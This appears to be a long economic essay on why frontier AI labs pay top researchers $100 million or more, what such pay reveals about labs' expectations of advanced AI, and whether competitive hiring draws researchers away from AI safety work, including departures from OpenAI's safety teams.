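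Hiring is only one possible reason the labs are so close. They also read the same papers, buy similar chips, study each other's products and have many of the same ideas independently. Moonshot AI is a useful comparison because it is based in China, away from the job market that connects the American labs. In July its Kimi K3 came within three points of the best model. On the harder October index, K3's successor was 12 points behind the leader, while Meta, despite its many recruits from OpenAI and Google, was eight points behind.

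## Why a company would pay one researcher $100 million

Ordinary economics can explain much of a $100 million offer to one researcher, without assuming that the company is making a mistake or betting that AI will soon transform the world. The offer looks like one or the other if Google and Meta can keep improving their models after losing some of their most famous researchers.

### Small differences in ability

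Sherwin Rosen described the superstar effect in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), using surgery as one example. Most patients would pay well over 10% more for a surgeon who saves 10% more lives, since two worse surgeons can't substitute for a better one. But a surgeon operates on one patient at a time, while a singer's recording can reach millions of people at little extra cost, so small differences in ability lead to much larger differences in pay among singers.

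Anson Ho applied this to AI researchers in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. He estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while other very popular singers earned closer to $5–25 million, and he doubts that she is nearly that many times better. Pay is also more unequal in jobs with a wide reach. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, but for truck drivers the ratio is 1.4.

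Suppose one researcher would make a product 1.1% more valuable and another would make it 1% more valuable. If the product is worth $100 million a year, the better researcher is worth an extra $100,000 a year. If the product is worth $50 billion a year, the same difference is worth $50 million a year.

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier used this reasoning to explain chief executives' pay in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). They estimated that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise a company's value by only 0.016%. The companies were so large that this small difference could justify paying the best chief executive several times as much as the 250th. If the same applies to AI, researchers' pay should rise and fall with the budgets they influence, whatever their employers believe about superintelligence.

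Pay for top AI researchers was rising well before the current bidding. Akcigit and colleagues found that inflation-adjusted top-1% earnings among AI researchers in US industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while top academic pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000. The difference fits Rosen's account, since universities have few chips and no product with a billion users, though companies also had more money to spend.

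Ho is cautious about how much the superstar effect explains. Nobody has a good measure of a researcher's quality, and the available tests use small, isolated tasks that don't much resemble work on a frontier model. Some famous researchers also manage teams, so part of their pay is for what other people produce. The best researchers may also be much better than their colleagues. If research takes five skills whose effects multiply, someone who is 20% better at each is about 2.5 times as productive.

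The effect also weakens when a lab already has many stars. Ho mentions a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers independently search the same pool of ideas. If each has a 30% chance of finding any given idea, the first researcher finds 30% of them, the second adds 21%, and the tenth adds about 1%. A lab with few stars should therefore bid more for another than a lab with many. This fits Meta in 2025, when it was behind and reportedly made the largest offers.

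### The cost of a researcher and the cost of compute

The $300 million package that Meta reportedly offered was spread over four years, or $75 million a year. That is about 0.1% of the company's $72.2 billion in capital spending in 2025. If a recruit made that spending 0.1% more productive, Meta would gain about as much as from another $75 million of equipment, enough to cover the recruit's pay for the year.

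However, Meta doesn't spend all of that money on AI. Some of it pays for the buildings and machines that run Facebook and Instagram, and Meta uses many of its AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show users. A better way of training language models would help only part of the business, so the recruit would have to improve that part by more than 0.1%.

Zitron (2026) published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and he says the Financial Times verified them. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025. Of this, $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, presumably mostly for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's 2026 compute commitments at about $50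 billion, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

Anthropic disclosed its costs in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Total compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

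The table shows how much more productive a researcher would have to make each budget to cover their own pay.

| Budget | Size per year | Gain that covers $75 million a year | Gain that covers $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, all capital spending, 2025 | $72.2 billion | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| OpenAI, all compute, 2026 | about $50 billion | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Anthropic, all compute, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | about $40 billion | 0.19% | 0.25% |
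| Anthropic, training, research and internal use, at the rate of the first half of 2026 | about $11.9 billion | 0.63% | 0.84% |
| OpenAI, research and development payments to Microsoft, 2025 | $10.59 billion | 0.71% | 0.94% |

Even for the smallest budget, a gain of less than 1% is enough to justify the pay. If 100 people had contributed equally to the tenfold gain in efficiency that Meta claims for its new team, each would have raised efficiency by about 2.3%. But a lab has to compare a star researcher with the person it would otherwise hire. If someone paid $2 million a year would make Anthropic's research compute 2% more productive, a star paid $75 million would have to make it about 2.6% more productive to justify the extra pay.

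A shortage of chips makes such gains more valuable. Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers want more computing power than it has, so it can't speed up its research just by buying more chips. But the blogger Zvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A company with spare money and too few chips may be willing to pay a researcher more than the cost of the chips their work saves, because it can't get those chips yet.

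Compute spending has also been growing quickly, fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. It has to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year to September 2027. A researcher on $75 million a year would again need to bring a gain of only about 0.1% on that sum to cover their pay.

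A calculation based on revenue gives a similar answer, and it doesn't rely on the expectation of superintelligence that may be behind these enormous budgets. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $46 billion a year, and in the first half of the year it kept about 66 cents of each dollar after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing. A researcher on $75 million a year would therefore cover their pay if a slightly better model raised sales by about a quarter of a percent.

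A lab may be able to justify this much pay for one exceptional hire, but it cannot pay everyone this way. Anthropic's stock-based pay was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. That is about a quarter of its compute bill, even without one large class of share awards that the company could not record as an expense until it went public. Including these awards, Anthropic had $26.8 billion of stock-based pay still to record in mid-2026, or about $5 million for each of the roughly 5,300 people it employed that September. OpenAI's stock-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

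### Why researchers receive so much of what they are worth

A lab would pay a researcher at most what they are worth to it, but how much it has to pay depends on what others would offer. Suppose a researcher is worth $100 million to one lab, $60 million to a second and $3 million to any other employer. The first lab has to offer a little over $60 million if the second bids, but only a little over $3 million if it doesn't.

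Large budgets don't raise pay by themselves. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found in *Executive Compensation* (2010) that top executives' pay at American companies barely rose between the 1940s and the early 1970s, even though the companies grew a great deal. In AI, Meta's arrival as a determined bidder in 2025 could have raised pay even if researchers had become no more valuable. If so, offers should fall when a rich bidder withdraws, even while compute budgets keep growing.

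### Weakening a rival or learning its methods

A lab may also pay more for a researcher because losing that person hurts a competitor. If the recruit's work is worth $100 million to the lab and the competitor's loss is worth another $30 million, the lab could bid up to $130 million. The competitor has a similar reason to pay more to keep the person.

A lab hiring to weaken a rival would offer more to someone at a close competitor than to an equally able person at a university. It might also give the recruit few chips and little work. Meta's hiring does not fit this pattern well. Pang came from Apple, which was not a leading developer of frontier models, and the new team rebuilt Meta's pretraining. Weakening OpenAI may have been a welcome side effect of other hires, but Meta evidently wanted the researchers' work too.

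Acquiring know-how is a more plausible motive. If a failed experiment costs $5 million and a recruit can tell a lab to skip 20 of them, the lab saves $100 million, even if the recruit contributes no new ideas.

Know-how from a rival loses value quickly, because the lab can use it only once and the rival's methods soon change. A lab that mainly wants this know-how should pay much less for someone who left the rival a year ago than for someone who just left. It should also pay less for the second member of a team than for the first, since they remember many of the same experiments. A lab that wants research ability would have neither reason to pay less.

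A four-year pay package suggests that the company expects more from a recruit than a few weeks of useful information. But the company may also use a long package to keep the recruit from taking that information, and the company's own methods, to the next bidder. The length of the contract is therefore weaker evidence of what the company is paying for than how quickly a researcher's market value falls after they leave a lab.

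### Recruits who attract others

A famous researcher can attract other people to a lab, as when colleagues followed Pang to Meta and Jumper to Anthropic. If one star persuaded ten researchers to join for $5 million a year less each than they otherwise would, the lab would save $50 million a year.

Showing that this motive matters would require data on what the followers earned. If they joined for less than similar people with no connection to the star, the star's pay was partly a recruiting expense. If they received equally large packages, the lab may simply have wanted the whole team. A lab that pays for reputation should also offer more to a famous researcher than to an equally productive but little-known one.

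High pay for one person can lead existing staff to demand more. If 500 researchers heard about a colleague's $75 million and each got a raise of $150,000 a year, the raises would cost the company another $75 million a year. Anthropic avoids some of this expense because Amodei refuses to match outside offers, but it may lose people as a result.

### Overbidding

Labs could also be paying too much by mistake. In 1971, three petroleum engineers, Edward Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, described how oil companies lost money at auctions for drilling rights. Nobody knew how much oil a site held, so the company with the most optimistic estimate tended to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

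Suppose a researcher is worth $50 million to any of five labs, and each lab's estimate is typically off by about $20 million in either direction. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five averages about $73 million. If the labs raise their bids until only one is left, the winner has to beat the second-highest estimate, which averages about $60 million. With ten labs, that figure rises to about $70 million. A careful lab would therefore bid below its own estimate.

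A company making a large offer also risks overpaying. The current employer usually knows the researcher best, and if it declines to match the offer, it may know that the person is worth less. Anthropic is a partial exception, since under Amodei's policy on outside offers it could lose even people it values highly. A rival learns less when Anthropic doesn't make a counter-offer.

If overbidding is common, researchers who attracted many bidders should turn out worse, relative to their pay, than those who attracted few. Labs should also make fewer mistakes when they rehire former employees, whose work they already know. An early departure alone doesn't prove that a lab overpaid, since the researcher may have been worth their pay while they stayed. It also tends to limit the lab's loss, because people who leave usually give up shares they haven't yet earned.

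### Shares that rose after employees received them

Some researchers were never offered anything close to $100 million but have it because their employer's shares became far more valuable. An employee stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, usually the share's estimated value on the day the company grants the option. The options that Anthropic staff held at the end of 2023 let them buy shares at an average price of 52 cents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. The reported price for the company's listing in November 2026 was $83.

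At these prices, about 1.2 million options are worth $100 million after subtracting the cost of buying the shares. The same shares were probably worth about $630,000 when Anthropic granted the options. The marketplace Hill estimates that 598 employees other than the founders will hold at least $100 million in shares or options. It used a model because the filing doesn't list most individuals' holdings.

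These gains depend more on when someone joined than on how good a researcher they are. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, which would be worth more than $1.1 billion at the listing price. The company also offered shares to administrative staff. Separating luck from deliberate pay requires valuing a package on the day the company granted it. Meta's shares already traded publicly in 2025, so its reported offers were large from the start, although the $1.5 billion figure for Tulloch also assumed that the share price would do very well.

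A rising share price can still push up later offers. In April 2026, Anthropic arranged for staff and other shareholders to sell some shares at $25.91 each, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At $83 a share, an award worth $30 million in April would be worth about $96 million. Employees who leave can keep what they have earned but usually lose the rest. Of the $119 billion in paper gains on Anthropic's options at the end of September, staff had yet to earn about $46 billion. A rival hiring one of these employees may have to replace tens of millions of dollars in lost options before it offers a raise.

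## What pay says about the labs' beliefs

Outsiders can't see what a lab's leaders privately expect from AI, but they can see some of what the lab pays. One way to get from pay to beliefs is this argument:

1. A company offers a researcher no more than it expects to gain from hiring them.
2. One researcher could be worth $100 million only if advanced AI is near and whoever builds it first takes most of the reward.
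3. Labs have made offers of that size.
4. The labs therefore believe that advanced AI is near and that the contest is winner-take-all.

### Testing the premises

Companies seem to price researchers by what they expect to gain from them. Segye Ilbo reports that Graig Paglieri, who runs the recruitment firm Randstad Digital, says employers now value top AI researchers as they once valued companies they wanted to buy. Employers may still overbid by mistake. At Meta, the expectation behind an offer may also be mainly Zuckerberg's. He wrote in a memo of 30 June 2025 that Meta's structure lets it act "with vastly greater conviction and boldness" (Fortune, 2025).

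High pay at the other labs may be weak evidence of what those labs believe, because one convinced bidder with enough money can raise pay across the industry. At OpenAI's British subsidiary, average pay including shares rose from about $1.47 million in 2024 to $3.1 million in 2025, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), which attributes the increase to the contest that Meta started. If so, OpenAI was responding to Meta's bids, and its pay could have doubled without any change in its own expectations.

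The second premise is the weakest. A researcher can justify $75 million a year in pay by making a lab's compute less than 1% more productive, whatever the lab expects of the next decade. According to 虎嗅网, Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta was making huge offers and called them fairly cheap compared with the value a company creates. He could have been thinking of value from superintelligence or just from sales. Even Ho, who thinks the race pushes up pay, writes in his essay for Epoch AI that he isn't sure what exactly the labs are racing toward.

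The article on 虎嗅网 argues that employers bid according to what they would lose if a rival got the researcher, and that they can keep this up only as long as their cash flow allows. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, and Amazon's share will soon exceed the cash its business brings in. If offers fall when money gets tight, while the labs' leaders still predict superintelligence as confidently as before, then the offers depended more on cash than on the leaders' beliefs.

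Meta acknowledges that it made some offers of $100 million. Its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that the $100 million was total pay for some recruits, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*.

The conclusion also combines two beliefs that a lab could hold separately. A lab might expect AI to match people at most intellectual work within three years but have little reason to pay a fortune to be first, because it thinks several rivals will get there within months of each other and then compete on price. Another lab might think such AI is decades away but pay heavily to win soon, because it thinks whoever has the best chatbot now will keep most of the users.

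Different features of an offer bear on the two beliefs, and each has a more ordinary explanation too.

| Feature | Belief it could reveal | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very high total pay | Either | The product has a billion users |
| Most of the pay comes early | AI is near | The recruit gives up shares at the old employer |
| The job is to automate AI research | AI is near | Automation makes research cheaper |
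| The lab bids more for people from its closest rival | Winner-take-all | The lab wants the rival's methods |
| Pay depends on being first | Winner-take-all | Being first brings publicity and customers |

Pay that depended on which lab won would be the most direct evidence that labs believe the race is winner-take-all. But the packages the press has described in detail depend instead on the share price and on how long the recruit stays.

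### How much one offer should change an outsider's mind

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a given lab expects advanced AI soon. Suppose also that a lab with this belief has a 90% chance of making a $100 million offer, and a lab without it has a 60% chance. Out of 100 such labs, 20 expect advanced AI soon, and 18 of those make the offer. Of the other 80, 48 make it too. So only 18 of the 66 labs that make the offer, or 27%, expect advanced AI soon. An outsider who sees a lab make the offer should therefore raise their estimate from 20% to 27%.

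The answer depends heavily on the 60%, as the table shows. The last column is for an outsider who starts at 50%.

| Chance that a lab makes the offer without expecting advanced AI soon | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% |
| 10% | 69% | 90% |
| 1% | 96% | 99% |

Accepting the second premise in effect means choosing the bottom row. The case for a higher figure is that ordinary economics can justify the pay. Such offers were almost unheard of before 2025, which might suggest that ordinary economics doesn't make them very likely. But budgets were also smaller then. Meta's capital spending grew from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and that growth could explain the timing just as well as a change of belief could.

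Several offers from one lab are not much stronger evidence than one. A single decision by Zuckerberg probably led to most of Meta's offers, so a second and third add little to the first. If the three were independent, they would raise the probability from 20% to 46%.

By the same figures, only 2 of the 20 labs that expect advanced AI soon make no such offers, compared with 32 of the other 80. The chance that a lab making no such offers expects advanced AI soon therefore drops to 6% (2 of 34). That estimate would be misleading for Anthropic, which has other reasons for its policy of not matching rivals' offers. A lab with a strong reputation may also not need to pay as much, whatever it believes.

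### Early pay, cash and shares

The timing of a researcher's pay may be better evidence of a lab's beliefs than the total. Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to a New York Times report cited in Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). If Meta paid the full $100 million in the first year and spread the rest evenly, he would get $50 million in each later year. A lab that expected AI to take over his work soon would value his first year most and might pay more for it.

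But *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Meta's offers included compensation for shares that recruits lost by leaving their old jobs, and recruits will want that money early. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether Meta also front-loaded the pay of recruits who lost little by leaving. Recruits who doubt Meta's prospects, or expect AI to replace them, will also ask for money sooner.

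A lab that expects its value to multiply should prefer to pay in cash. If its shares will soon be worth ten times as much, giving a recruit $100 million in shares today will cost the other owners $1 billion. OpenAI's British subsidiary paid its 110 employees about $117 million in salaries and $225 million in shares in 2025, so shares made up two-thirds of the total. Taken alone, this counts slightly against the idea that OpenAI expects to win an enormous prize. But OpenAI lost $21 billion that year, so it had good reason to save cash, and shares also encourage employees to stay.

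Meta has more cash than the start-ups it hires from. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, report that Google and Meta have given researchers share packages that the recipients could turn into cash within months. Young labs offer shares that might one day be worth more, but recruits may have to wait years to sell them. Meta's quick payments may therefore show only that it is using its financial advantage.

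In March 2026, Meta gave each of six senior executives options that could be worth up to $625.6 million, according to *Meta executives could earn nearly $1 billion each if they hit goals* (Zillman, 2026). The options pay out in full only if the company's value rises from about $1.5 trillion to $9 trillion by 2031, which would take growth of about 43% a year for five years. This is only weak evidence that the board expects transformative AI, because the options cost shareholders little if Meta misses the target. A board that thought $9 trillion unlikely could grant them more freely than one that expected it.

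### Why sign people for years if AI will soon do their work?

Kopytoff points out that companies predicting huge job losses from AI still depend on people to build it. Long contracts make this stranger. Meta's reported 2025 offer to Tulloch ran for at least six years, until 2031 or later. If Meta expected AI to surpass its best researchers by 2028, it was offering to pay for at least three years of work it would no longer need.

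A long pay package doesn't commit the company to keep the researcher. Most of Pang's pay depended on Meta's share price and on how long he stayed, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Is Reportedly Paying an Apple Engineer Over $200 Million*. A company that no longer needs a researcher can usually dismiss them and keep the shares they haven't yet earned. A lab might also be willing to pay $200 million for two crucial years of work, but spread the money over four so that the researcher doesn't leave after one. If part of the pay is in shares, the later years' pay can also give the researcher part of what the lab gains if it wins the race.

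Uncertainty about when AI will replace researchers gives a lab another reason to offer a four-year package. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance at the end of each year that AI will take over a particular researcher's job. The chance that this happens before the fourth year begins is about 49%, yet the lab still expects to need the researcher for an average of 3 of the next 4 years, or 3.7 of the next 6. If the yearly chance is 50%, it expects to need the researcher for 1.9 of the next 4 years. A four-year package is therefore some evidence that a lab isn't nearly certain AI will take over within a year or two, but a lab that thinks this is quite likely within four years could still offer one.

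Four years is also a customary period for share awards at technology companies, and many researchers leave well before the end. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from People in AI, a company that tracks such moves, cited by 虎嗅网. The typical researcher at Anthropic has been there for only 0.8 years, according to the same article, but that isn't a sign of high turnover, because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%. If a staff grew that much at a steady pace over a year and nobody left, the median time in the job would be 0.83 years.

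### What the labs hire for and what Zuckerberg has said

A lab's choice of recruits can be better evidence of its timelines than what it pays them. Lilian Weng's job at OpenAI includes using AI to improve the training of later models. A lab that thought this was decades away would have little reason to give the work to such a senior researcher, though it might still want to automate routine experiments to save money.

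Anthropic has recruited people who are unlikely to improve its chatbot and whose work makes sense mainly if AI is about to have large effects. In June 2026, the Stanford growth economist Chad Jones joined its institute while on leave to study AI and economic growth, according to 新智元. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, joined in the same six months. But economists are cheap compared with star AI researchers, and their names help a company's reputation, so Anthropic could have hired them even if it thought large effects were only a possibility.

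Zuckerberg has explained his reasons more openly than most. In the June 2025 memo, he wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He also wanted Meta to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", which is a goal for catching up with rivals rather than a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. He was writing to his staff to announce eleven recruits, so he had reason to sound confident.

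The memo promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", and Zuckerberg repeated this aim a month later. Fortune (2025) wrote that the mission seemed strangely small next to the resources behind it, as if he mainly wanted people to make better Instagram videos. If so, the pay makes sense as an investment in products that billions of people already use.

Lazarus (2025) reports in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that in September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said he would rather spend too much than too little. He said that "misspending a couple hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate", but that a company that plans for superintelligence in five years will be out of position if it is possible in three. He also conceded that an AI bubble might burst.

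This reasoning doesn't require him to think that three years is likely. Suppose that being late would cost Meta $1 trillion, about two-thirds of its value in March 2026, and that building too early would waste $200 billion. Let p be the chance that superintelligence is possible in three years. Building early is then the better bet if

p × $1 trillion > (1 − p) × $200 billion

which holds whenever p is above about 17%. If being late would cost $2 trillion, 9% is enough. Zuckerberg could therefore think that superintelligence within three years is quite unlikely and still spend as he does. Paying a researcher $300 million adds only 0.15% to the $200 billion at risk.

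The waste might also be smaller than $200 billion. Zuckerberg told investors that if superintelligence took longer, Meta would at worst have to "slow building new infrastructure for some period" until it had grown into what it had built, according to Gizmodo. He has acknowledged that Meta's survival does not depend on AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep raising money. A $100 million offer from a company that could run out of money is therefore better evidence of strong belief than the same offer from Meta.

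His remarks on who wins are vaguer. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, he argued in August 2026 that spreading superintelligence widely would stop a few companies, governments and institutions from gaining too much power. He also argued that it matters for the balance of power if labs that build AI for such institutions lead. He evidently thinks being ahead brings influence, but he spoke of several labs leading, which doesn't fit well with a contest that one company wins outright.

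### Reading timelines from interest rates

Economists have tried a similar inference with financial markets, where far more people put money behind their expectations. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect AI to kill them. With less saving and more borrowing, rates have to rise. A standard formula for this, in simplified form, is

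r = δ + m + γg

where r is the real interest rate, δ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

If δ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If growth stays at 2% but there is a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate is 8%. A long-term rate is roughly an average of the yearly rates expected over its term, so it should rise long before AI arrives. Ten years at 3% followed by twenty at 11% would give a thirty-year rate of about 8.3%.

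Real interest rates at horizons of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. The second possibility is hard to rule out. An investor who expects transformative AI soon can borrow at today's rates and profit when they rise, but that may take years, and few investors can bet enough to move the market for government debt.

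Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the theory itself, on the grounds that economic growth is "not really one thing". People may get more of what they already buy, or they may get new things that no amount of money can buy today. Someone who expected AI to produce a cure for ageing might save more to afford it, which would push rates down. People who fear a catastrophe may keep saving as usual, whatever the theory implies. And since rates reflect an average of what investors expect, a chance of very fast growth and a chance of long stagnation could cancel out.

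A different model makes low interest rates harder to reconcile with widespread belief in transformative AI. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI takes over people's work and that the richer a household is when AI arrives, the more of the new AI labour it controls. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, much as labs compete to be first. In the main scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates to 10–16%, from about 3% without it.

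Interest rates reflect what investors in general expect, while researchers' pay reflects what a few companies with inside knowledge expect to gain. Low rates alongside $100 million offers could mean that the labs expect transformative AI and most investors don't, or that neither group expects it and good researchers are simply worth a lot to very large companies. Interest rates also don't show which company will win, so they can test only the belief that transformative AI is near.

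### Researchers who refuse or leave

Researchers know more about the technology than most investors do, and some have turned down very large sums. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Zuckerberg approached more than a dozen employees of Thinking Machines Lab after Murati refused to sell the company to Meta. Startup Daily's *YEAH BUT NAH* reports that none of them joined at the time, and puts the offer to Tulloch at $1 billion before bonuses and share-price gains. Meta called a figure of $1.5 billion "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*.

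A co-founder could refuse $1 billion out of ordinary optimism about a young company, without holding unusual beliefs about AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the co-founder owned 5% of the start-up. The stake would be worth $600 million on paper at the company's $12 billion valuation, and $2.5 billion at the $50 billion valuation that investors later discussed. If the company would otherwise fail completely, a co-founder who refused $1 billion would earn more on average as long as the chance of reaching $50 billion was above 40%.

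Short timelines could also make a researcher care less or more about pay. Someone who expects AI to make everybody rich, or to end in disaster, has less use for a fortune and may prefer to work with people they trust, while someone who expects AI to make their skills worthless may want as much money as possible now. A researcher who thinks the contest is winner-take-all would also care which lab is likely to win, so those who turned down Meta in 2025 might have doubted Meta rather than AI.

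Tulloch joined Meta a few months after refusing. When others left Thinking Machines Lab for OpenAI in January 2026, a former OpenAI researcher in touch with its staff told Kahn and Goldman that the moves had "more to do with money than otherwise". The start-up's chip shortage and unclear product plans may also have contributed. Pang's departure from Meta after seven months looks costly, because most of his pay depended on staying. But OpenAI may have replaced the pay he gave up, in which case his move is weak evidence of his beliefs.

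Leaving the industry altogether is more informative than moving to a rival, because no rival makes up the lost pay. The researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 out of fear of the race gave up a job at one of the best-paying companies in the world, which makes that fear more credible than a public statement would. The resignation doesn't show how soon the researcher expected the race to end, since a person can find it too dangerous to join without knowing that.

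## Does competitive hiring pull researchers out of safety work?

Labs pay most for capability work, so people who hold the driver view expect high pay to draw researchers out of safety. Resignations alone can't show that this is happening, because researchers may leave for another lab's safety team or stop doing safety work without changing employers. The table distinguishes five possibilities.

| What happens | Example | Effect on the amount of safety work |
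|---|---|---|
| A safety researcher takes a capability job elsewhere | Lilian Weng left OpenAI's safety team and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab | Falls |
| A lab moves safety staff to other teams | Pavel Izmailov moved from safety to reasoning models at OpenAI | Falls if the new work has little to do with safety |
| A researcher leaves a nonprofit or university for a lab's safety team | A professor of computer science joins Anthropic to study its models | Stays the same or rises, but less of it is independent |
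| Someone who would have gone into safety never does | A graduate takes a better-paid engineering job | Lower than it would have been |
| Safety work also improves a product | A lab trains a model to follow instructions more reliably | Stays the same, but capability work may speed up |

### How many people do safety work

The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* reports a 2025 count of about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety, at 68 organisations, and about 500 in AI governance and policy. The technical group was growing by 21% a year.

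The count lists roughly 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Its compiler estimated these numbers from websites, and they are probably too low. A researcher at a university centre listed with 10 people replied that the true figure was about 18. The count also omits people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe themselves as doing it. The careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the number of people working on major AI risks at several thousand, according to the EA Crux Project.

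At 21% annual growth, a technical safety field of about 600 people adds more than 120 a year, so even a few dozen departures would not shrink it. Those departures could still do harm, because newcomers can't immediately replace people who have led a team.

### Why people left OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI's losses of safety researchers are the best documented. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power, but disbanded the team after less than a year.

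Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left OpenAI by May 2024. The company had reportedly fired two of them, Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. The December 2023 post announcing the team's grant programme credited ten people outside administration and communications, only three of whom were still at OpenAI five months later.

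Leike said that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had been "struggling for compute". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly around the time it builds AI as capable as people. Neither gave pay as a reason, which proves little by itself because people rarely say they are leaving for money. But Kokotajlo also gave up shares to be free to criticise the company. Leike's new employer, Anthropic, pays well too, but higher pay at OpenAI would not have given his team more compute.

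An agreement to stop poaching would not have helped Leike, but competition may still have caused his trouble. If OpenAI gave chips to products rather than safety research because its rivals were close, competition for customers harmed safety work without any rival hiring its researchers.

Most of the well-known people whose next jobs are public stayed in safety or close to it. Miles Brundage, who led policy research, and Steven Adler, who led research on dangerous capabilities, left in 2024 and founded a nonprofit that presses labs to keep high safety standards, according to 莊's *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌*. Andrea Vallone, who studied how ChatGPT should respond to users in emotional distress, left in late 2025 to join Leike's team at Anthropic. Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence, which is harder to classify because it aims to build superintelligence as well as make it safe.

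Weng, who now works on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, is the clearest example of a switch to capability work. But the named cases can't show how often safety staff as a whole make that switch, because journalists follow famous people and those who leave in protest usually say so. A less senior safety researcher who took a better-paid job in pretraining would attract no attention.

### The departures of 2026

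Johannes Heidecke, who succeeded Weng as head of safety systems, left in July 2026 as OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reasons for the merger but no reason from Heidecke for leaving.

Joshua Achiam announced in the same week that he would leave OpenAI after about nine years. From September 2024 he had led the Mission Alignment team, which was meant to keep OpenAI's work in line with its aim of benefiting all of humanity. OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026 and made him chief futurist. Achiam said he had no particular reason for leaving, had considered it for a long time and felt the moment was right. He also thought he could now pursue safe AI just as well from outside a frontier lab, since the whole world knows what the technology might do, according to 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*.

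吕 describes Achiam's last post as nominal because he no longer reviewed new products before their release. If so, OpenAI had given up much of his safety work five months before he left.

Senior people outside safety also left OpenAI. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists the former operating chief Brad Lightcap and the revenue chief Denise Dresser, who announced their departures in the same week of August. The heads of OpenAI's science programme and its video team had left in April. OpenAI may have had trouble keeping senior staff in general, so its safety departures are weaker evidence of a problem specific to safety than they first appear.

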